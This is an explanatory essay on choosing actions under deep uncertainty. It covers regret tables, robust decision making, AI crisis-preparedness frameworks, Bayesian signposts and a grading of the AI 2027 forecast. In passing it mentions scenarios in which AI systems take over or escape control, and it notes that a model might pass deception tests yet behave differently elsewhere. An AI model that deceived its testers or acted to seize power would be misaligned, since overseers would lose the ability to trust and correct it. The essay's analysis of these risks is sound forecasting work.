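People can use a set of scenarios to choose an action without first combining the scenarios into one number. They list possible actions, judge how well each would work in each scenario, and look for the scenarios where each action fails. Suppose a ministry can pay for one of three programmes. Programme A trains workers to use today's AI tools. Programme B prepares for an emergency, with a fund to replace lost wages and a team that can shut down dangerous AI systems. Programme C hires technical experts who can do some of both jobs. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 100 for how well each programme would work.

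| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: train workers | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| B: prepare for an emergency | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| C: hire experts | 70 | 65 | 55 |

If the ministry counts any score below 40 as a failure, A fails in the take-off scenario and B fails if progress is slow. C passes in all three scenarios, so it is robust, although it is the best choice in only one.

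### Regret and thresholds

The regret of an action in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best action for that scenario. If progress is slow, programme A does best, with 90 points, so choosing C, with 70, means a regret of 20.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

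A cautious ministry could choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is C. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret. It doesn't require probabilities, but it therefore leads to the same choice whether the chance of take-off is 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

Suppose the ministry gives slow progress a weight of 80 per cent, continued progress 15 per cent and take-off 5 per cent. A then has the highest expected score:

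0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 = 79.5.

C's expected score is 68.5 and B's is 37. C's is 11 points lower than A's, which the ministry might accept if A's score of 0 in take-off represents irreparable damage. But in that case the score should probably be far below 0. If it were −300, A's expected score would fall to 64.5, and C's would be higher.

Often the ministry needs to know only which side of a threshold a probability falls on. Suppose only slow progress and take-off are possible, and slow progress has probability *p*. A beats C when

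90*p* > 70*p* + 55(1 − *p*),

which is when *p* is above 55/75, or about 73 per cent. By the same method, B beats C when *p* is below about 38 per cent. Two officials who put slow progress at 45 and 70 per cent disagree a good deal about the future, but both should choose C. They would need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of a threshold.

A threshold is only as reliable as the scores used to calculate it. If C scored 80 instead of 70 under slow progress, A would beat it only when *p* was above 85 per cent. The officials may therefore gain more from checking C's score than from arguing about how fast AI will progress.

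### Testing a plan in hundreds of futures

The ministry can score three scenarios by hand, but in robust decision making, analysts use a computer model to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts normally predict the future and then look for the best action. Here they start with a plan, run it under many sets of assumptions, and search the results for the conditions that separate its failures from its successes. They call this search scenario discovery. The resulting scenarios describe when the plan fails, and decision makers can then change the plan and test it again.

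The method is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to results. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California, faced this problem with climate change. Its 2005 plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but did not account for a changing climate. In 2007, RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures up to 2030. In 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than expected, including the cost of water shortages, which the agency counted as failure.

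The analysts varied six uncertain factors, and a combination of three explained the plan's failures: rain and snowfall decreased by at least 10 per cent, at least 3 per cent less of that water reached the underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan should do reasonably well unless all three happen together.

The agency then had to decide what to do immediately and what it could postpone. RAND tested a version of the plan that kept the same first steps and had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years, acting if the gap grew too large. This alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. Adding every available improvement at the start would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose regular reviews with some early spending on recycling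 and on storing surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures.

Lempert and colleagues helped develop the method, so they are not neutral about its success. But their second example shows how it can change an argument. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a scheme in which the government covered insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the scheme would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that two mattered most: how likely a very large attack was, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The official estimates had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. In RAND's analysis, the scheme saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed it, though not necessarily because of the analysis.

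### From failures to a probability threshold

Simulated futures, like the scenarios in any set, need not be equally likely, so 120 failures in 200 do not mean that the water plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing. People still need some idea of how likely a failure is to decide whether it is worth preventing. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) also assessed likelihood in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, a study of the Port of Los Angeles.

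Protecting a container terminal against flooding costs the port least when it is already upgrading the terminal. The researchers assumed that the upgrade would happen in 2020 and that protection would add 1 per cent to the cost of the upgrade. Without protection, frequent floods might force the port to replace the terminal early. The researchers assigned probabilities to processes they considered well enough understood, such as the expansion of warming seawater. At this stage they did not assign probabilities to five other factors, including the terminal's lifetime and a sudden acceleration in sea-level rise from melting ice. They tested 500 combinations of values for these five factors.

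Protection cost more than it saved in 327 of the 500 futures. In a few of the other 173, it saved up to 20 times its cost. Scenario discovery found three conditions that together usually made it worthwhile:

- melting ice makes the sea rise early and fast, by about two metres in total by 2100;
- the terminal lasts more than 50 years;
- storms and tides push the water noticeably higher above its average level than they do today.

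Protection was worthwhile in 109 of the 113 futures where all three conditions held. It was also worthwhile in 64 other futures, so the description is accurate but incomplete.

The researchers then calculated how likely the group would have to be for protection to be worth buying. If *P* is its probability, the port breaks even when

*P* × (average saving in the group) + (1 − *P*) × (average saving elsewhere) = 0.

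The second average was negative because outside the group the port usually paid for protection it did not need. The break-even probability was about 7 per cent, so the port only had to judge whether the three conditions together were more or less likely than that.

The first condition had a probability of 14 per cent in one set of sea-level projections and 16 per cent in another. For the probability of all three conditions to reach 7 per cent, the other two would need a joint probability of 44 to 50 per cent, or roughly two in three each if they were independent and equally likely. The port had never kept a terminal for more than 50 years, and the change in storms and tides was at the high end of the evidence. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably leave this terminal unprotected.

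Treating the 500 futures as equally likely would have led to the opposite decision, because the group contains 113 of them, or 23 per cent, well above the 7 per cent threshold. The researchers say they make no claim about how likely the sampled futures are, but they weighted them equally within each group when calculating the threshold. They note that if the futures with the largest savings are less likely than the rest, the true threshold is higher, which would strengthen the case against protection.

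They also ran a conventional analysis with probabilities for nearly every factor. It led to the same recommendation, with at most a 16 per cent chance that protection would pay off, even for a terminal that lasted 100 years. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both analyses used the same model of the port and much of the same evidence about the sea. The clearer advantage of robust decision making here is that the port's staff could see which judgements their decision depended on. They know more about how long terminals last than about melting ice, so they could check the judgement about terminal life themselves.

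### Choosing actions for AI

The water agency and the port could simulate their problems, but proposals for applying similar methods to AI depend more on people's judgement of how each action would work.

Katzke's framework, developed for the AI research group Convergence Analysis, is meant to compare strategies for reducing existential risks, such as human extinction. A researcher picks uncertain features of the world that matter to a strategy, such as when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe, and combines their possible values into scenarios. For each scenario, the researcher asks whether the strategy would block the likely routes to catastrophe ("threat models") and whether it would help the world along a route to safety (a "theory of victory"). Katzke suggests that theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than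 one that avoids many.

A theory of victory should ideally keep reducing the risk of catastrophe instead of just holding it low. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty give nine scenarios, which a researcher can consider one by one. Katzke cites the AI company Anthropic's plans for different levels of difficulty, which suggest that developing better ways to measure the safety of AI systems is a robust action. Such measurements could show that a system is safe if making AI safe turns out to be easy, or convince other people of the danger if it turns out to be impossible.

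Larger sets are much harder to use. Katzke describes a study of European competition law whose factors gave 486 combinations, so the study assessed the law against each factor separately. This misses the effects of combinations. For example, early AGI might be welcome if making it safe is easy, but disastrous if making it safe is hard. Another study had 15,116,544 combinations and used experts' forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios, which are therefore only as reliable as those forecasts. Katzke also expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so people will still have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

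Sarma and colleagues advise governments more directly in their largely machine-drafted RAND report. They recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would need a lot of preparation, especially where little has been done. They separate policies that are useful in most scenarios from those whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050. The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on it arriving soon, while the case for waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it arriving later.

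Policies that depend on timing need triggers for reassessment, meaning observable events that prompt a government to review its assumptions. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising plans that assume slow progress.

They warn against treating such events as automatic triggers for a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and achieved top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years, and none of these achievements alone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what each one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The water agency's threshold could lead directly to action because a gap between supply and demand is itself the problem, while an AI test result is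 only a sign of a problem.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, an August 2026 proposal by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, is closer to the ministry's table. It compares government capabilities across AI crises. A capability is something a government can do to a particular target, such as stopping the deployment of a dangerous AI model. The crises fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. In each class, the researchers look for scenarios that cover all eight combinations of three features with two values each, such as whether somebody intends the outcome.

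For each capability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the crisis call for this capability? Could a competent government put it together in time without having prepared? Would the response fail without it? They then rate its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects, count only those in which it changes the course of the crisis, or consider only the worst scenarios.

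In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If larger studies confirm this, a government could start with those two before agreeing how cautious to be. But under the rule that counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use.

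More troubling, a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in most of the scenarios that called for it. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that prepared 11 of them might still fail. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as illustrations because they supplied the ratings themselves. A full version with 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would require rating 1,820 combinations, ideally with several experts rating each.

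### Scenarios outside the table

An action is robust only to the scenarios included in the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting capabilities list towards terrorist attacks. Leaving the scenarios unweighted does not fix this, because the number of each kind then acts as a weight. They also found that most of the scenarios in their own library fit the British government's Take-Off future better than Slow Burn, so a capability that does well across the library may be much less useful if progress is slow.

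Adding one scenario can change which action looks robust. Suppose the ministry adds a future in which private companies hire away its technical experts, and A scores 85 there, B 40 and C 10. C's largest regret rises from 25 to 75, while B's stays at 60, so B replaces C as the action whose largest regret is smallest. This happens even though B's scores in the original scenarios have not changed and A scores higher than B in the new one.

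Simulating thousands of futures does not solve this, because a simulation, like Polyscene, is limited to what the people who build it put in. Choosing which features will vary before writing the scenarios, as Mengesha and colleagues did, partly helps because critics can then see what is missing. Scenario discovery also helps, by identifying the conditions under which a plan fails. An outsider who reads that the water plan fails under three conditions can suggest a fourth that nobody tested.

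Planners can favour actions that do not depend on the details of a crisis. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The ability to test large numbers of people quickly would have helped with either disease. However, nobody can check in advance whether such general preparations will suit the next crisis.

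### Extreme cases and the cost of caution

One extreme score can decide the outcome under minimax regret. Suppose B's score in take-off rises from 80 to 180 because preparing for an emergency turns out to be far more valuable there. C's largest regret becomes 125, but B's is still 60, so the rule selects B. It would select B even if take-off had a 1 per cent chance, continued progress 15 per cent and slow progress 84 per cent. B's expected score would then be 36, less than half of A's 83.1.

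If slow progress and take-off are the only possible scenarios, B has the highest expected score when the chance of take-off is above 25 per cent. People can take the extreme case seriously and still disagree about B, because one may put the chance of take-off at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent. Since the choice depends on this probability, regret is more useful to the ministry for finding the scenarios that deserve attention than for making the final choice.

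Caution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Some people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues reply that one could use this argument to justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never pursued because of those rules.

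In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says that people commonly make the mistake of minimising regret instead of maximising impact. For example, some avoid five-year projects because AI might make their work obsolete. Ord says this risk might reduce a project's expected value by 20 or even 50 per cent, but the project could still be the best choice if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternatives.

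Regret in a decision table is different from the feeling that Ord describes. Suppose a long project is worth 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early, while a short project is worth 1 either way. The long project's largest regret is 1, if AI arrives early, and the short project's is 9, if AI arrives late. Minimax regret therefore favours the long project, as Ord does. The people he criticises imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived early, but forget what they would have missed if it arrived late. His objection is stronger in cases like the ministry's, where minimax regret favours C even though A is expected to do better.

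Ord does not recommend betting everything on the most likely date either. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he uses the example of Kokotajlo's AI forecast, which gives a 28 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after that and 24 per cent for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. Ord wants governments to do more to hedge against early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily.

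He proposes that a group cover every plausible period, with each member specialising in one. This avoids making everyone a generalist, but it does not always beat a good general action. If the ministry split its money equally between A and B, and half the money achieved half the result, the scores would be 60, 55 and 40, and C would do better in every scenario. Splitting would look better if the first half of each budget did most of the good, as it often does when a programme starts with its most urgent work.

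Changing course later can cost less than hedging from the start, as the water agency found. Suppose the ministry begins with A but spends some of the money on being ready to switch to B. This lowers A's scores in the two slower scenarios to 85 and 45 but raises its score in take-off from 0 to 50. The plan's largest regret is 30, close to C's 25. With weights of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, its expected score is 77.25, close to A's 79.5.

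All of this depends on the ministry noticing take-off in time. If it takes two years to build an emergency team and the warning comes six months ahead, the plan may score 0 in take-off, just as A does. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about unemployment support. A government can wait for unemployment to rise before it pays out more, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the payment systems.

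## Checking scenarios against events and seeing how they affect readers

To notice a take-off in time, the ministry needs signposts, which are observable events or measurements that are more expected under some scenarios than others. Even a dramatic event cannot show which scenario is coming true if it is equally likely under all of them.

Suppose the ministry gives slow progress a weight of 50 per cent, continued progress 40 per cent and take-off 10 per cent. Its signpost is an AI system completing a three-week software project on its own by the end of next year. It puts the chance of this at 10 per cent if progress is slow, 30 per cent if progress continues and 80 per cent in a take-off. If the event happens, the ministry can revise its weights with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the chance of the event under that scenario, then divides each result by the sum of the results so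 that the new weights add up to 100 per cent.

| Scenario | Weight before | Chance of the event | Weight × chance | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 50% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Continued progress | 40% | 30% | 12% | 48% |
| Take-off | 10% | 80% | 8% | 32% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **25%** | **100%** |

The weight of take-off more than triples, but continued progress is now the most likely scenario because it started with four times as much weight as take-off. An official who announced that take-off had probably begun would be ignoring the starting weights.

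The ministry also learns something if the deadline passes without the event. The chances of that were 90, 70 and 20 per cent under the three scenarios, so their weights become 60, 37 and 3 per cent. This outcome matters more for the ministry's decision because it changes which programme ranks first. With the scores the ministry gave its three programmes earlier, hiring experts has the highest expected score before the deadline, and still does if the event happens. If the event does not happen, training workers has the highest expected score.

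A new record on a popular AI test would be a poor signpost. If one has a 95 per cent chance under the two slower scenarios and a 98 per cent chance in a take-off, seeing it raises the weight of take-off only from 10 to 10.3 per cent. Test scores can also fail to distinguish between people with different views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected very capable AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. But it also notes that someone who thinks the tests are a poor guide to such AI can expect rapid gains on them and still expect it to come late.

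It is easy to count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers report the same software project and the ministry updates its weights for each report, the weight on take-off reaches 61 per cent. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators rather than relying on one. The most relevant early sign of rapid gains, in their view, is how much AI speeds up AI research. The companies that do this research can measure the speed-up far better than anyone outside.

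### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to connect scenarios with forecasting. Most scenarios are too distant and too loosely worded to score. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested breaking each one into a cluster of questions about nearer events and giving these to skilled forecasters. Together, the answers should show which way events are heading, even though no single answer would identify the scenario.

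The accountancy partners could ask three questions about the end of 2027. Will an AI agent complete nine in ten returns in the firm's trial without correction? Will the average fee for a simple return have fallen by a fifth? Will the professional body have opened a consultation on dropping the signature rule? Answering yes to the first two and no to the third would fit the story in which nobody is left to sign returns. Answering yes to all three would point towards the story in which clients file their own returns with cheap software.

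The partners can learn from the forecasts before 2027. If forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of a consultation from 20 to 60 per cent in a few months, the partners can ask why. The forecasters also build up a record, which helps the partners decide whose judgement to trust. But the partners still have to decide how strongly each answer supports each scenario.

Intermediate milestones let people start to judge a prediction before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction about when powerful AI would arrive, but criticises it as imprecise and lacking intermediate steps. The article therefore defines powerful AI more exactly and sets out what would have to happen along the way for the prediction to be likely. It puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 per cent.

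The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method called conditional trees for finding the most useful questions. An interviewer starts with the question that ultimately matters, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asks an expert which nearer event would most change their answer. The interviewer then asks which other event would matter most if that one happened, and which would matter most if it did not. Each answer adds a branch to the tree.

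A good question needs an uncertain answer that would change somebody's mind. One simple measure of this is the average change in belief, weighted by how likely each answer is. For the ministry's software project, take-off rises by 22 percentage points with a probability of 25 per cent and falls by about 7.3 points with a probability of 75 per cent:

0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 7.3 = 11 points.

For the test record, the same calculation gives about half a point, so the software project is some twenty times more informative.

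For a study published in 2024, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and collected 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts that depended on the answers. By the institute's measure, the average tree question that would resolve by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The group of forecasters was small, and they were predicting how far they would change their minds, which may differ from how far they do when the answers arrive.

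### How a scenario from 2021 turned out

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes AI developments year by year. Astral Codex Ten says he got it all right, with some exceptions. Two events happened sooner than he expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had expected this in mid-2024, and an AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025.

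Kokotajlo also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialise. Second Thoughts quotes one of the people behind AI 2027 as acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". But Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a newsletter highly critical of AI 2027, credits him with foreseeing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

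This record is impressive but hard to score. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, is Kokotajlo's co-author, so he was not a neutral judge. Nobody had agreed in advance which sentences were predictions or how close a date had to be to count as correct. Many people made predictions about AI in 2021, and readers tend to remember one that turned out well. A fairer test would compare the scenario with what other well-informed people expected at the time.

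### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is easier to check because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outside reader around October 2025, judged that events were only about a month behind the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published the first full grading in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was harsher, concluding that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

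| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | Three to nine months | Up to two months |

The coding prediction was far too high. The best score was 72 per cent when the authors made the prediction, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

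Another low score arose because the authors later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research on AI software in early 2025. Suppose a scenario has the speed-up growing from 30 to 50 per cent in a year, and its authors later conclude that it grew from 10 to 30 per cent. The speed-up grew by as many points as they predicted, but it only reached the scenario's starting level, so the measured pace is zero. When Second Thoughts discussed the score of 17 per cent for this measure, one of the authors replied that most of the shortfall came from such a revision.

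The overall figure also depends on how the authors grouped their predictions. Averaging all 15 gave 75 per cent, but seven of those were about computing power, where events had mostly kept pace. The authors preferred to average within each category first so that computing power would not dominate, which gave results between 58 and 66 per cent. This choice is reasonable, and it lowered their own scenario's score.

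They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on schedule. AI agents that order food or book travel had appeared but struggled to attract many users, while coding agents were changing programmers' work. Some of these predictions were easy, and they admit that one description of how companies train AI was already true when they published it. Others were hard to settle. The story predicted that AI systems would no longer behave as outrageously as some chatbots did in 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly prompted this.

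Forecasters can use the measured pace of events to revise a scenario's dates. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes an advance from automated coding to superintelligence over the whole of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, this advance would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved the advance to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

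The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the project had removed some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 test scores. Part of the rise may therefore come from no longer counting the missed coding prediction. The largest remaining error concerned public worry about AI, which had not grown in the survey the project used. China's government also did not appear to have merged the country's leading AI projects, which it does in the scenario. But the gap between American and Chinese models was about seven months, close to the six months predicted.

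Kokotajlo treated this grading as a forecasting method. Three other methods, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave a similar date for automated coding, and he took this agreement as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the numbers for all of the methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards the answers they already believed.

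### The surprise of November 2026

By 18 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no later grading of the whole AI 2027 scenario, but it had reported on one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027.

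In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent even in the fastest of their models. All the forecasters in the group now thought that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

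How much this should change other people's views depends partly on how reliable the estimate is. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

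An example with invented numbers shows how much the reliability of a report matters. Suppose a speed-up has a 4 per cent chance under a cautious model and a 40 per cent chance under a faster one. If we know the speed-up happened, it favours the faster model by 10 to 1. Now suppose we have only METR's report, and that METR would certainly report a real speed-up but would also have a 20 per cent chance of reporting one if there were none. The chance of the report is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2, or 23 per cent, under the cautious model and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52 per cent, under the faster one. The report favours the faster model by only about 2.2 to 1.

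Naam reaches a different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He finds that between June and October, the length of real research task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 predicts. This finding and METR's estimate could both be right, because METR relied on scores from well-specified tests, and real work is messier than the tasks in most tests, which have to be easy to mark. The two findings also concern different companies, and Naam says that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

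The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of AI replacing a company's researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He argues that a plan should work whether events come in 2027 or later.

### Early accuracy and the later branches

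Even if everything AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and 2026 came true, that would be little evidence about whether AI systems will seize power in 2030. The scenario's two endings share every event up to the committee's vote, so none of those events is evidence for one ending over the other.

Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 10 per cent to rapid progress that ends in a takeover, 40 per cent to rapid progress that ends well and 50 per cent to slow progress. The early events have an 80 per cent chance of happening under either kind of rapid progress and a 20 per cent chance under slow progress. If they happen, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a takeover to 16 per cent and of rapid progress that ends well to 64 per cent, and lowers that of slow progress to 20 per cent. A takeover has become more likely only because rapid progress has, and a good ending to rapid progress is still four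 times as likely as a bad one.

The parts of *AI 2027* that determine which ending happens are also the hardest to check. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model has the right goals until something goes properly wrong. This is slightly too strong, since researchers can test for deception, but a model that passes might still behave differently elsewhere. In a discussion on *sorenj's shortform*, another reader said that events were still in the part of *AI 2027* that was easy to predict. Its authors expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell with confidence whether the rapid climb would begin in 2027.

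### When readers act on a scenario

A published scenario can change the events it describes, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. If the accountancy partners keep hiring trainees because of their own story, the firm will have enough people to sign returns in 2032. Anyone who checks the story against events will then find that its ending didn't happen, even though the story served its purpose.

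Anyone whose warning was wrong can make the same excuse, so it needs evidence. The partners could look for minutes showing that they hired because of the story. They could also look at similar firms that stopped hiring in 2028. The warning was probably sound if those firms have nobody left to sign returns, and probably wrong if they are managing well. Comparisons are much harder for a scenario about the whole world, because no one can observe what would have happened if nobody had read it.

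Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by stating what they assume about how people will respond. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, although its published explanations implied that they allowed for possible slowdowns. If a government stopped AI development in 2027, that would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong, but it would make them impossible to score. The group is itself campaigning for a slowdown.

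Readers' responses can also make a scenario more likely. Future Scouting warns that stories of inevitable catastrophe could discourage investment in safety research and undermine trust in the institutions that govern AI, but offers no evidence that AI 2027 has done so. A scenario about a race might also persuade each side that the other is already racing. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read a paper, apparently AI 2027. In the same interview he worried that if the United States paused, China would not. AI 2027's race ending dramatises this concern, but he may well have held it before reading the story.

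### How people read AI 2027

Future Scouting reports that the AI 2027 website had nearly a million visitors. Lifland told Filan that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He said most of it was positive, including from people who disagreed with the scenario but thought it worth reading.

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many readers took the story as a firm prediction, but some clearly did. Lifland says that people focused on the date more than the team had expected, partly because of the title, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median forecast. When the group published later dates, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* made it sound as if a scheduled event had been postponed. Journalists also attributed Lifland's forecasts to Kokotajlo, although the website labelled them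 correctly.

The authors had tried to prevent some of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" when they introduced the scenario, and hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality". Lifland says they wrote a second ending partly because they feared that a single one would make them look too confident. But they also chose to write a story because it feels more real than an abstract argument, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The vivid writing helped people read to the end, but it probably also made them more likely to forget the caveats.

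Future Scouting makes a more serious charge, that AI 2027 is speculative fiction "dressed up as rigorous analysis". It argues that the graphs, equations and technical appendices make the work seem more scientifically rigorous to readers than its methods justify. It also cites the AI critic Gary Marcus, who gave eight conditions in the story a 5 per cent chance each and calculated the chance of all eight being met as about four in 100 billion. His calculation wrongly treats the conditions as independent.

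Lifland accepts some criticisms of the timelines model but rejects nearly all the arguments that this sort of exercise has little value. He thinks a concrete scenario gives people a clearer picture of the danger. The charge of false rigour is partly justified for the charts, because the model behind them had errors, but less so for the story, which contained enough definite claims for its authors to publish a list of their own mistakes.

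Lifland was most disappointed that so few people responded with good scenarios of their own. Some readers submitted alternatives, but he found them less exciting than he had hoped. Public debate was therefore mostly about whether one story was right, and much less about how it compared with others.
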